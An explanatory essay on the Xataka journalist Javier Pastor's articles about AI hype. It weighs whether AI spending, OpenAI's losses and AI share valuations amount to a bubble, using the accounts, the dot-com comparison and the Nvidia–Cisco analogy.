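# Javier Pastor on AI hype and the question of an AI bubble

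## Who is Javier Pastor, and how did his view of AI hype develop?

Javier Pastor is a Spanish technology journalist and a senior writer at Xataka, a Spanish-language technology news site. Like many journalists, he has asked whether artificial intelligence is worth what companies spend on it and whether it can do what their executives promise. These questions became pressing after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon and Meta, often called "Big Tech", put tens of billions of dollars into data centres for AI, and investors valued young, loss-making firms very highly. Some observers saw the start of a new industrial revolution, while others saw a repeat of the boom in internet shares that collapsed in 2000. Pastor has written sentences that would support either view, so the exact wording and dates of his arguments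 matter.

Javier Pastor describes himself on his Xataka On profile page as a computer scientist turned journalist who has covered almost everything in technology and specialises in hardware, operating systems and cryptocurrencies. He also keeps a personal blog, Incognitosis. He lists neither finance nor AI among his specialities. He came to AI as someone who tries out products and follows the companies that make them, and this shows in his two main articles on AI and money, where he doesn't forecast profits or try to work out what AI shares ought to cost.

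Xataka started in 2004 and belongs to the media group Webedia. In 2024 it launched an English edition, Xataka On, which reports that the parent site has more than 29 million users a month. Pastor's articles reach English readers through this edition, where other writers adapt them. Alba Mora adapted his article on the dot-com years, and Karen Alfaro adapted his article on Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. Both are credited as adaptations, not translations, which leaves the adapter some freedom. The argument and examples are probably Pastor's own, but particular adjectives may not be, so it would be unwise to infer much about his views from a single one.

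### The financial terms

Capital expenditure (capex) is money that a company spends on things it will use for years, such as data centres and chips. The company pays at once, but accountants spread the cost over the life of the asset, and the share they count as an expense each year is called depreciation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years. Its revenue for the year is $6 billion and its running costs are $5 billion. After subtracting $2 billion of depreciation, it reports a loss of $1 billion. But it has paid out $15 billion and taken in $6 billion, so its cash burn is $9 billion, which it has to cover with savings, loans or money from investors. If it buys no chips the following year and nothing else changes, it takes in $1 billion more than it pays out but still reports a loss of $1 billion. A headline about how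 much an AI company "lost" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the reported loss or the cash burn.

Annualised revenue needs similar care. It is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. A firm that took in $1 billion in November has annualised revenue of $12 billion, even if it earned only $7 billion in the twelve months to November. While a firm is growing quickly, its annualised revenue is higher than its revenue in any full year so far, and if customers leave, it may never earn that much.

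A valuation is what a whole company is worth, judging by the price investors pay for its shares. For a listed company, it is the share price times the number of shares. For a private company, it is usually the price per share in the latest funding round times the total number of shares, including the great majority that were not sold in that round.

In *Have we been partying like it's 1999*, the economist Paul Krugman defines a bubble as a time when asset prices "lose touch with reality", a phrase he takes from Robert Shiller's book *Irrational Exuberance*. Prices rise well above what the assets' likely future earnings can justify. This is hard to judge during a boom because nobody can observe future earnings. Economists also disagree about how often bubbles happen. Shiller held that they are common and have deep roots in human psychology. He shared his Nobel prize with Eugene Fama, whose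 efficient markets hypothesis holds that asset prices are highly rational. Someone who follows Fama would take a high price for AI shares as a sign that well-informed people expect high profits.

### Three claims that "hype" runs together

People who call AI "hype" may mean that the technology does not do what its makers promise, that AI companies lose money because building and running the systems costs more than customers pay, or that the companies' shares are overpriced. Any of these can be true without the others, and each requires different evidence. Users and testers can judge a product now, and a company's accounts will show a loss, but a judgement about share prices depends on future profits.

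In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, the writer John Gruber called the generative-AI revolution real but said OpenAI was the centre of an investment bubble. His reason was that OpenAI has no "moat", meaning no lasting technical advantage that would keep competitors out. He compared it to Netscape, an early maker of web browsers. Investors in 1995 thought that buying Netscape was a good way to bet on the future of the web, and they were right about the web but wrong about the company. On this view, the technology can succeed completely even if investors in its best-known company do badly.

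A company can also lose money on a product that people like and pay for. The podcaster Joan Boluda explained how in *3218. Por qué pierden dinero las empresas de IA* (2026), whose title means "Why AI companies lose money". He divides their costs into infrastructure (the capex described above), training, and inference. Training is the computation that goes into making a model, including experiments that the company discards. Inference is the computation that the finished model uses for each request, so it is the cost most directly tied to use. To use invented figures again, if ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month and cost $8 a month to serve, the company has $120 million a month left over. If it spends $300 million a month on research and training, it loses $180 million a month while making money on its average customer. Whether that is foolish depends on how many customers come later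 and how much the next model costs to train. Boluda also points out that an occasional user consumes far less computation than someone who uses an AI agent heavily. With a flat subscription, some customers can therefore cost more than they pay even when the average customer is profitable.

Some of these claims can also be true while others are false in other ways. A company that sells chips to AI developers can make large profits even if nobody likes the developers' chatbots, as long as the developers keep ordering chips. And a profitable company is overpriced if its investors have paid for twenty years of growth and it grows for only five.

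Pastor does not separate the claims in this way. His dot-com article lists high valuations, small revenues and heavy losses together as one warning sign, and disappointing results as another. This is understandable in a short news article, but it means that evidence for one part of what he wrote is not automatically evidence for the rest.

### The sequence from 2024 to 2025

Xataka On did not exist in 2023, so there is no English record of Pastor's work from the first full year of ChatGPT. Anything he published about AI that year would have appeared in Spanish, at Xataka or on Incognitosis. His articles from 2024 onwards don't show whether he was already sceptical in 2023 or began as an enthusiast.

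The available record begins on 23 April 2024 with a review of an Apple desktop computer. The dated list of headlines on Xataka On runs from that day to 6 August 2024 and has 64 entries. More than half are about AI, and the others cover subjects including passkeys, VPNs, cameras and an asteroid. The headlines show what Pastor was writing about and something of the tone, but they are weak evidence of what he thought, especially where an adapter helped word them.

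Most of the criticism in these headlines is a reviewer's disappointment with products, which has no direct bearing on share prices. On 24 May 2024 he covered the advice from Google's AI to glue cheese to pizza, which came from an eleven-year-old Reddit comment. Four days later his headline called the results so far of Google's search overhaul "a disaster". In June he wrote about the chaos in Amazon's project to make Alexa a rival to ChatGPT and, on the same day, argued that Big Tech could not go on making mistakes on such a scale. On 20 June he judged that Microsoft's new "era of PCs with AI" had delivered on everything except the AI. He called ChatGPT and its rivals "boring and dull" on 24 June, and on 30 July he called Apple's first AI features "everything but revolutionary".

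Pastor's headlines also mentioned money early on, but hardly as an accusation. On 16 May 2024 he wrote that Microsoft had found a way to conquer the AI world with money and had spent nearly $30 billion so far. Later headlines treated the free ChatGPT as a hook for the paid version (30 May), the spread of AI services as the return of "subscription fatigue" (6 June), and Apple's AI as an excuse to sell more iPhones (12 June). On 13 June he suggested that Microsoft probably wanted to be rid of OpenAI in the end. The last headline, on 6 August, is the only one about share prices, and covers a very bad Monday for the "Magnificent Seven", the stock market's nickname for seven large US technology companies. None of the 64 headlines contains the word "bubble".

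The list is not uniformly hostile. In a headline on 26 June 2024, Pastor attacked the European Union's "regulatory obsession", arguing that AI would advance at two speeds and Europe would end up losing. He would be unlikely to fear this if he thought the technology was empty. On 5 August he reported that OpenAI had built a detector of AI-written text that worked almost flawlessly but did not want to release it.

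By early 2025 Pastor had turned to returns and markets. The two relevant articles are undated on Xataka On, but outside events suggest rough dates. *Satya Nadella Is Skeptical About the 'AI Revolution.' The Reason Is Simple* discusses a podcast interview that Pastor called recent. Dataconomy's *Satya Nadella just exposed AI's biggest lie* (2025) covered what appears to be the same interview on 21 February 2025, so Pastor's article probably appeared in late February or soon after. The title of the other article, *25 Years After the Dot-Com Bubble*, suggests about March 2025, because the Nasdaq Composite, the share index most closely tied to the internet boom, peaked on 10 March 2000 (Poynter, 2015). The Nadella article therefore likely came first, though this is not certain because journalists are not always strict about anniversaries.

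In the Nadella article, Pastor said outright that most large companies building AI systems were losing money, and he called the spending a gamble, "probably the biggest in history". He added that OpenAI, his main example of a company burning cash, was also the best placed to win. In the dot-com article, he discussed share prices and gave reasons for and against calling the boom a bubble, without concluding whether it was one.

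Pastor's subject was mainly what changed. In mid-2024 he was asking whether particular products worked, and by early 2025 he was asking whether AI as a whole would make money. The stakes were higher, but his conclusions were more guarded than his headlines from the previous summer. Some of that contrast may arise because the 2024 record consists of headlines, which are blunter than the articles under them. He also stated plainly in the second article that AI was already affecting several industries, including programming, so it would be wrong to describe his writing as growing steadily more pessimistic.

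### Articles that are not his

Several of Pastor's colleagues at Xataka write about the same companies and the same worries, so it is easy to credit him with their work by mistake. Enrique Pérez, in *OpenAI Will Reportedly Lose $5 Billion This Year*, warned that without new investment the company might have only twelve months left. Javier Lacort, in *Microsoft Needs Time to Balance the Revenue From AI Systems*, compared Microsoft's fast-growing AI revenue with its infrastructure spending, which was quadrupling. Lacort shares Pastor's first name, and Xataka On links to Lacort's article at the foot of Pastor's piece on the dot-com bubble. It is less clear who wrote a Xataka article of 16 September 2024 with a title about OpenAI burning money as if there were no tomorrow. Fundación Cotec (2026), a Spanish foundation that promotes innovation, lists it among its sources without naming an author.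 Pastor used a similar phrase about OpenAI a few months later, but so did many other technology journalists, so the similarity does not establish that he wrote the article.

The same caution applies even more to 2026, when Xataka's coverage grew more pessimistic. On 29 July, Amparo Babiloni (2026), in *A menos que veamos ese amplio crecimiento económico*, wrote that there were strong arguments that AI was in a bubble. Her article was prompted by Nadella's warning that "this film" would not end well without broad economic growth. Pastor's article some seventeen months earlier had a similar theme and also centred on Nadella, so a reader relying on memory could easily confuse the two. A few days later, Alejandro Alcolea (2026), in *Si esperas un pinchazo de la burbuja de la IA*, reported the opposite view from Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, who holds that this time is different.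 In October, Rubén Andrés (2026), in *Problemas en el horizonte*, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion below expectations. The bluntest of the four articles is a 6 December opinion column, *OpenAI tiene mala pinta* ("OpenAI looks bad"), in which Andrés P. Mohorte (2026) argued that a *Financial Times* report on the company's finances ought to disturb anybody.

It is not known whether Pastor's view has changed since the dot-com article. No 2026 article of his own on the subject has turned up, though he may have written one. The bylines on the articles described above do not support the conclusion that he moved from an open verdict in 2025 to near alarm by the end of 2026.

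## Does AI earn enough to justify what is spent on it?

In two short paragraphs at the end of *Satya Nadella Is Skeptical About the ‘AI Revolution,’* Pastor called AI a gamble because Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google were spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres without being sure of a profit, while most companies building AI models were losing money.

Spending on AI may be worthwhile even if it is a gamble, and Pastor did not claim otherwise. He gave no odds of success and did not work out how much AI would have to earn to justify the spending. The only profit target in his article comes from Microsoft and OpenAI, which, he wrote, will not count a system as artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) until it generates $100 billion in profit.

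The argument also groups together companies in very different financial positions. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta make large profits from software, advertising, shopping and cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet), so they can fund a data centre that loses money for years. OpenAI has no such business and depends on investors. Pastor's remark that most AI builders are losing money fits OpenAI well, but it fits Google or Microsoft only if it refers to their AI work, not the whole company.

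### Microsoft's announcements in 2024

Pastor had already tried to add up Microsoft's commitments in May 2024, in *Microsoft Already Knows How to Conquer the AI World*, prompted by a $4.3 billion investment in France. Xataka On (2024) printed a dated list of twelve announcements with the article, from Australia on 23 October 2023 to France on 13 May 2024. The largest amounts after France's were for Germany ($3.4 billion), the US state of Wisconsin ($3.3 billion), and Australia and the United Kingdom ($3.2 billion each). Microsoft gave no amount for Thailand. The other eleven add up to $28.3 billion, which became "nearly $30 billion" in the headline.

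Microsoft had only announced these investments, although the headline describes them as spending. The French plan ran to 2027 and included training a million people and supporting 2,500 start-ups, as well as a data centre with up to 25,000 advanced chips. The total is therefore a poor guide to what Microsoft paid for data centres in those seven months, but it gives an idea of how fast its commitments were growing.

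A month later, in *Microsoft’s Agreement With OpenAI Was Only the First Step*, Pastor put the figure at more than $30 billion for new data centres, plus $10 billion invested in OpenAI. In the same paragraph he mentioned the $68.7 billion that Microsoft had paid for the games company Activision Blizzard. The data centres that struck him as a colossal commitment in 2024 therefore cost less than half as much as Activision Blizzard. Pastor doesn't ask in either article when Microsoft would earn the money back. He was writing about its strategy for beating its rivals, and he seems to have been rather impressed by it.

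### How far spending has risen

Big Tech's capital expenditure came to about $410 billion in 2025. The total expected for 2026 kept rising during the year. In February it was $630 billion, according to Fortune's *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy* (2026). By the end of April it was nearly $700 billion, according to Goldman (2026) in *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year*, who added that no one knew where the construction would end. In August, Alcolea (2026) put it at $760 billion in *El gasto en IA se ha salido de la escala nivel* ("AI spending has gone off the scale"). Journalists do not always count the same companies or the same kinds of spending, so part of the increase may come from differences in counting. Even so, the $130 billion difference between the February and August figures is more than four times the total of Pastor's Microsoft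 list.

In June 2026, OpenAI head Sam Altman called the amount of spending the most valid criticism of AI at that moment, as de Luis (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, sobre el derroche OpenAI*.

### What the equipment has to earn

Whether $760 billion is too much depends on how much the equipment earns before it wears out or goes out of date. Suppose a hypothetical company buys $100 billion of AI equipment and writes it off evenly over five years, or $20 billion a year in depreciation. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue, 60% is left to cover that depreciation. To break even, the company needs yearly revenue of $20 billion divided by 0.6, or about $33 billion.

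Now suppose the equipment is useful for only three years. Depreciation rises to $33.3 billion a year, and the revenue needed to break even rises to about $56 billion. The company has to sell two-thirds more each year, although its product, prices and customers have not changed. The example leaves out interest on borrowed money and the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

According to IEEE ComSoc's *AI Data Center Boom Carries Huge Default and Demand Risks* (2025), Harris Kupperman, founder of the hedge fund Praetorian Capital, argues that data centres will lose value faster than they can generate revenue, because the buildings need so much upkeep and the chips go out of date so quickly. His argument depends heavily on how long the chips remain useful, and investors disagree about that.

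IEEE ComSoc also warns that AI companies may need fewer data centres than Big Tech is building if they learn to get reliable answers from less computation. After Microsoft backed out of a $1 billion data-centre investment in March 2025, analysts at the bank UBS wrote that the company, with lease obligations of roughly $175 billion, had most likely overcommitted. Judging by the totals for 2026, any caution in the industry was short-lived. Cheaper computation would lower the value of a data centre's capacity, but it would also cut the running costs of a developer such as OpenAI.

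If all of Alcolea's $760 billion were spent on equipment like that in the example, Big Tech would need about $253 billion of additional revenue a year if the equipment lasted five years, or $422 billion if it lasted three. Those figures are too high, since some of the money buys land and buildings, which last far longer than chips, and some of the equipment serves ordinary cloud customers. But they cover only one year's purchases, and the equipment bought in 2025 has to pay for itself too.

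The writer Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion of combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by July 2026. That is a large sum for two young companies, but well short of $253 billion. Todd's count leaves out the AI services that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell, and any extra advertising revenue that AI brings to Google and Meta. Big Tech's AI revenue can't simply be added to his total, because developers rent much of their computing from Big Tech. The same dollar could be counted twice, first when a subscriber pays OpenAI and then when OpenAI pays a cloud company. OpenAI also pays part of its rent with investors' money, so some of Big Tech's AI revenue doesn't come from subscribers.

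### OpenAI's losses

Besides the remark about burning cash, Pastor wrote in early 2025, in *25 Years After the Dot-Com Bubble, a New Concern Is Looming*, that the revenues of companies like OpenAI were meagre compared with their losses. He never examined OpenAI's accounts in detail in his signed articles, and outsiders at the time had to rely on leaks and forecasts. Ma (2024) had reported in *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* that the company expected to lose $5 billion that year. Pérez had given the same loss, with revenue running at around $3.4 billion a year.

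Much better figures became available in June 2026, when somebody leaked OpenAI's audited accounts to Ed Zitron, a blogger and public relations consultant who argues that generative AI is a bubble. The *Financial Times* verified the figures, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster*. Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, listed the main items from the accounts in *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*. The table combines these items with the net losses that Gizmodo and others reported.

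| OpenAI, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue (serving customers) | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development (mostly training models) | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Net loss | 5.09 | 38.53 |

OpenAI's 2025 loss has been reported as both $21 billion and $38.5 billion, and both figures are correct. The smaller is the operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business, including research, exceeded revenue. The larger is the net loss, which also counts items from outside the daily business. Clark (2026), in *OpenAI's $38 Billion Loss Raises Bigger Questions About AI Economics*, explains that accounting charges from OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, completed in October 2025, inflated the net figure.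 These charges were not spending on chips, salaries or electricity.

How fast OpenAI's losses grew also depends on the measure used. Its net loss was more than seven times larger in 2025 than in 2024, while its operating loss was 2.4 times larger. Gizmodo called the jump in net loss a rise in the "burn rate", which confuses a reported loss with cash burn. The operating loss is the better guide to whether AI earns enough to cover its costs.

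By that measure Pastor was right about OpenAI. In 2024, the last full year before he wrote, it had an operating loss of $2.37 for every dollar of revenue. In 2025 that fell to $1.60, because revenue grew by 253% while the operating loss grew by 138%.

That pattern seems to have continued into 2026. Mohorte cites two press figures for OpenAI's third-quarter loss. The *Financial Times* put it at $13 billion, and the *Wall Street Journal* at $10.9 billion, with an operating margin of −109%. He finds that margin terrifying. It means OpenAI lost $1.09 on operations for each dollar of revenue, which would be dreadful for most businesses but is better than in either of its two previous years. If the $10.9 billion is the operating loss, quarterly revenue was about $10 billion, or three-quarters of OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025. Revenue can grow that fast and still fall short of expectations, which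 is why Andrés could report a $20 billion shortfall in October.

Cash is the more urgent problem. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, equal to more than half its revenue, and had $73 billion in cash, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI reconoce pérdidas de 3.700 millones en Q1 2026* (2026). By 5 December the figure for the year was $45 billion, 80% above plan, according to Qué!'s *El gasto de OpenAI en 2026 se dispara* (2026). The headline uses the Spanish word for spending, but the figure must be cash burn. The implied plan was $25 billion, and OpenAI's total costs had already reached $34 billion in 2025. A company growing this fast is unlikely to have planned to cut its costs by a quarter.

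If both figures are right, OpenAI burned about $41 billion in the last three quarters of the year, or nearly $14 billion a quarter. Without new money, the $73 billion would shrink to around $32 billion by the end of December, enough for a little over two more quarters at the same rate. This estimate is rough because investors may have paid in more since the spring. Mohorte writes that OpenAI has been looking for money since September. It first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion, and still had not closed the round in early December.

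In November 2025, OpenAI was planning for large annual losses through 2028 and a profit by 2030, with about 14 times Anthropic's cash burn (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*). Later that month, the bank HSBC forecast a funding shortfall of about $200 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI won’t make money* (2025). Because OpenAI planned for losses, a loss in 2026 is no evidence that the plan has failed, but a cash burn 80% above plan is more worrying.

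### Can AI companies outgrow their losses?

Fast growth helps a company only if customers pay more than they cost to serve. Enough of them will then eventually cover even a very large research bill. Otherwise, each new customer adds to the company's losses. Zitron had long maintained that generative AI loses money on its customers. In a November 2025 podcast, he put OpenAI's inference costs alone at two or three times its revenue.

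The accounts that Zitron obtained contradict this, as Lovely pointed out. If Zitron had been right, inference would have cost OpenAI between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2025, but its cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Zitron has since argued that training should count towards the gross margin. Lovely replies that this is a different argument, and he is right. Training costs the same whether a model has a million users or a billion, so a growing company can spread the cost over more customers.

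Lovely notes that OpenAI expects to lose $115 billion before it makes a profit, nearly four times the previous record of $31.5 billion, set by Uber. He thinks OpenAI might never make a profit, and he does not claim that its business is sustainable.

The growth argument is weakest on sales and marketing. A reader with more than a decade in start-ups objected that Lovely had left these costs out, and the figures in the table give the objection some support. After paying to serve its customers, OpenAI had $1.05 billion left in 2024 and $5.57 billion in 2025. It spent more than that on sales and marketing in both years ($1.11 billion and $5.73 billion), which left nothing from customers to pay for research.

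How bad this is depends on how long customers stay. If OpenAI pays once to win a subscriber who then pays for five years, much of its marketing is an investment, and it can cut back later. If its gross margin and all its costs other than serving customers had stayed at their 2025 levels, OpenAI would have broken even at about $62 billion of revenue. But if marketing keeps taking 44 cents of every dollar of revenue, as it did in 2025, no amount of revenue will be enough. Research costs don't depend on the number of users, but OpenAI's still rose two and a half times in one year.

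ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom only around 100 million pay, according to Mohorte, and free users accounted for 40% to 50% of inference spending in 2025. He also says that OpenAI subsidises its paying customers. Given the audited figures, this is hard to believe of the average subscriber, though it may well be true of the heaviest users. It is unclear how much of the computing for free users OpenAI includes in its cost of revenue. If it includes all of it, the margin on paying customers is considerably higher than 43%. If it counts some of it as marketing, the 43% figure overstates the margin of the business as a whole.

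Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, assessed a single model as if it were a business. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have both suggested that each model can make money even while the company loses it, because the company is already paying for the next, more expensive model. Epoch AI tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5, using press reports about the company's finances. By its estimate, GPT-5's revenue exceeded the cost of the computing needed to run it. After salaries, marketing and other operating costs, however, OpenAI most likely made a loss on the model even before counting research and development, and it did not recover the cost of developing GPT-5 in the four months before a newer model took over. Like the chip in the earlier example, a model has little time to earn back what was spent on it. A model that stayed competitive for two years would have far longer,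 but it could repay its development costs only if its revenue first covered salaries and marketing. No developer, however, can stop releasing new models while its rivals continue.

Growth alone can't solve the problem of competition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, doubts that developers of language models will have the near-monopolies that made today's technology giants so profitable. Fortune (2026) reported that he told investors to think of airlines instead, which have "small margins, intense competition, high expenses" and depend on hardware that other companies make. Air travel has grown for decades, but airlines have not been especially good investments. Pastor's dot-com article also listed fierce competition, with no model clearly ahead of the others, among the warning signs. OpenAI's gross margin rose in 2025, which is evidence against Marcus's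 prediction, but that is only one year, and a price war could reverse the increase.

Anthropic's results, made public in its filing for a stock market listing, are more encouraging than OpenAI's. Mohorte reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $567 million in the third. So a leading developer can cover its running costs and research for at least one quarter, which many sceptics had thought impossible, but Anthropic could not yet do so steadily. Based on the *Financial Times* figure, OpenAI's third-quarter loss was about 23 times as large as Anthropic's.

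Mohorte attributes much of the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI to their customers. Anthropic concentrated on selling to businesses from the start, while OpenAI serves a huge public that mostly pays nothing, and has changed direction several times. The contrast counts against one of Pastor's more optimistic remarks, that OpenAI was best placed to win the race. By December 2026, Anthropic was publicly traded, while OpenAI was still trying to complete a smaller funding round than it had wanted.

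## Is the AI boom like the dot-com bubble?

A company can lose money for years and still be worth what investors pay for it if large enough profits follow. In *25 Years After the Dot-Com Bubble*, Pastor asked whether AI investors were paying too much, as internet investors had in the late 1990s. According to Quartz, the Nasdaq more than doubled in the year before its peak in March 2000, then lost more than 75%, wiping out $5 trillion. The web address of the Spanish original, which Alcolea linked to in August 2026, contains the phrase *se cumplen 25 años* ("it is now 25 years"), which suggests that the article was published around March 2025.

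Pastor's example is Yahoo, an early guide to the web. Its advertising revenue rose from $1.4 million to $19.1 million within a year, and it went public in April 1996. Pastor writes that the shares reached $450 in 2000 and fell to $8.11 in September 2001, a drop of 98%.

Those two prices may not be comparable. A two-for-one split doubles the number of shares and halves the price of each, and later price histories usually adjust the old prices to match. Doublemesh, a business website, gives the same low as Pastor but a peak of $118.75. Four times that is $475, close to Pastor's figure, so two splits probably explain the gap. The real fall was 98%, 97% or 93%, depending on whether the $8.11 is adjusted for neither split, one or both. In each case, people who bought at the top lost nearly everything, although Yahoo was a real business with fast-growing revenue.

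### Pastor's five warning signs

Pastor lists five signs of a possible AI bubble, but most of them would also appear in a boom that ended well.

High valuations on small revenues bear most directly on share prices. Investors in any young company pay for revenue it doesn't have yet, and a rough calculation shows how much growth they are assuming. In autumn 2026 OpenAI sought money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, with revenue of roughly $40 billion a year. If it eventually keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, and investors then value it at 25 times its yearly profit, it would need $56 billion of profit and $280 billion of revenue to be worth $1.4 trillion. That is seven times its current revenue, and investors would still only break even. OpenAI has grown fast enough to make this conceivable, but very few companies have ever had so much revenue.

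Crowded competition mostly endangers individual companies. Pastor foresaw one winner and many losers, which is roughly what happened to internet companies: many disappeared, while Amazon and eBay became giants after a period of losses, as Ara notes in *AI, the bubble, and the danger of excessive expectations* (2025). Sound booms also attract rivals, so competition suggests overpricing only if investors value every rival as though it will win.

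Early in a sound boom, it is normal for executives to have promised more than they have delivered, because businesses need time to learn how to use new tools. This gap first raises doubts about the technology. It becomes a problem for shareholders if the price they paid for their shares assumed that results would arrive when executives said they would.

Pastor also complains that companies attach "AI" to every product, much as start-ups in the 1990s added "dot-com" to their names. This shows that marketers think the label sells. If investors paid more for a company simply because it had relabelled its software, that would be good evidence of a bubble, but Pastor gives no such case.

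Regulatory and ethical obstacles fit the list least well. New rules could reduce AI companies' profits, but investors who expect those rules will pay less for the shares, which makes a bubble less likely. The obstacles are a sign of overpricing only if investors ignore them. Pastor does say that people are largely overlooking the risks and that investors seem more speculative than rational. This claim is closer to the definition of a bubble than anything in his list, but he gives no figures to support it.

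### His reasons for doubt

Pastor argues that AI differs from the dot-com boom because it is at least as robust a product as the internet was when the bubble burst, and it already affects fields such as programming. This is a good reason to take AI seriously, but it doesn't distinguish the two booms, because the internet was also useful in 2000 and internet companies' shares still collapsed. Krugman accepts that the technological gains of the 1990s were real but does not think they justified the share prices.

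His stronger argument is that established companies, which can cover losses on AI from their other profits, are driving the boom. Many dot-com start-ups had no clear business model and raised money with little more than a web address and a good sales pitch.

But Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for foreseeing the 2008 US housing collapse, argues that highly profitable companies were central to the dot-com boom too. His examples, reported in *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent* (Rogelberg, 2025), are Microsoft, Intel, Dell and Cisco. Cisco survived the crash, but its shares fell by more than 80%. Even if profits keep a company out of bankruptcy, investors who paid too much for its shares can lose money.

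Pastor concluded that it was too early to tell whether AI was in a similar bubble. Specialists disagreed. In *There is an artificial intelligence bubble*, the economist Basco (2025) held that there was one, while the Argentine newspaper El Cronista reported that Goldman Sachs saw no bubble yet. Torsten Slok, an investment firm's chief economist quoted by Sur, thought the ten largest companies were more overvalued than their counterparts in the 1990s.

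A Spanish university study, *Inversion en IA y burbujas financieras*, used statistical tests for "explosive" periods, when prices accelerate upwards instead of drifting. It found isolated episodes but could not confirm a general bubble like the dot-com one. The tests use only price movements, so they cannot show whether future profits will justify the prices.

### The share fall of August 2024

Pastor had already raised the possibility of a bubble on 6 August 2024, the day after a sharp global fall in share prices. In *How Much Money Did Tech Giants Lose on Monday?*, he wrote that the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) had lost more than $1 trillion, and that the fall raised questions about whether AI's bubble was deflating. He acknowledged that estimates varied. *Magnificent Seven set to shed $800 billion in value* (Soni, 2024) gave its estimate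 while trading was still under way, and *Monday's stock market crash shows that the AI revolution isn't quite here* (Brady and Gordon, 2024) put the loss at more than $650 billion.

Pastor gave fear of a recession as the main reported cause, but he also blamed disappointment with AI. He mentioned a delay to Nvidia's new B200 chips and Warren Buffett's decision to halve his company's stake in Apple.

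Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, put much more weight on borrowed money. *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a disappointing US jobs report set off the selling and carry trades made it worse. In a carry trade, an investor borrows in a currency with low interest rates, such as the yen, and buys assets elsewhere that pay more. When the yen rises, the loan becomes more expensive to repay, and investors may have to sell in a hurry. Japan's TOPIX index fell 12% on 5 August, against 3% for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. If doubts about AI had been the main cause, the American index would probably have fared worse. The S&P 500 had recovered the week's losses by Friday.

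Investors did have doubts about AI at the time, and Soni reported that they had worried for weeks about the cost of data centres. But a single bad day is poor evidence of a bubble, especially as AI shares can fall for opposite reasons. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost 17% after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could build a strong model cheaply, as El Cronista recounts. In February 2026, software companies lost almost $1 trillion in a week because investors feared that AI worked well enough to replace their products, according to Fortune (2026).

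### Is Nvidia another Cisco?

In the August 2024 article, Pastor noted that Nvidia's value had dropped from $3.33 trillion in June to $2.47 trillion. He did not compare that value with the company's profits, and no other signed article of his on Nvidia's valuation has been found. In October 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth more than $5 trillion, as Ara reported, so anyone who sold during the August 2024 panic missed a doubling in value.

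Burry calls Nvidia the Cisco of the AI boom. Cisco made the equipment that directs internet traffic, and Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use. Both supplied the companies in a boom, and both became the world's most valuable company. Cisco's shares rose 3,800% between 1995 and 2000, bringing its market value to about $560 billion.

Cisco and Nvidia have had very different price-earnings ratios, meaning a company's value divided by its yearly profit. Cisco earned about $2.7 billion in its financial year to July 2000, so at its peak investors were paying roughly 210 times earnings. On 6 October 2026, Nvidia traded at less than 18 times its forecast earnings, a lower ratio than the S&P 500's (García Villarejo, 2026, *Nvidia gana atractivo en bolsa*). This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because forecast profits are usually higher than current ones. But even if investors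 had expected Cisco's profits to double, they were still paying more than 100 times forecast earnings.

Nvidia's price-earnings ratio is far below Cisco's in 2000. But a low ratio is less reassuring for a company that supplies an investment boom, because the boom also raises its profits. If AI companies cut their orders and Nvidia earned half the forecast profit, a price of 18 times forecast profit would turn out to be 36 times actual profit. The danger for shareholders is therefore that Nvidia's customers are overspending, which the ratio doesn't measure.

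Nvidia's shares were volatile in 2026. They had fallen 16% by early July, a loss of $1 trillion, according to *El desplome histórico de Nvidia* (2026). But by late August the fear of a crash seemed to have passed, Orange (2026) observed in *La fiebre de la IA desafía todas las señales de una burbuja*.

Nvidia's shares fell much further after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 11 November amid an investigation. *La bolsa vuelve a sonreír* (García, 2026) puts the fall at 41%. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, and the shares opened about 30% higher, according to *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia* (Combs, 2026). A 41% fall followed by a 30% rise leaves a share 23% below where it started. If forecasts had not changed and the shares had been near their October price when Huang left, they would have reopened at about 14 times forecast earnings.

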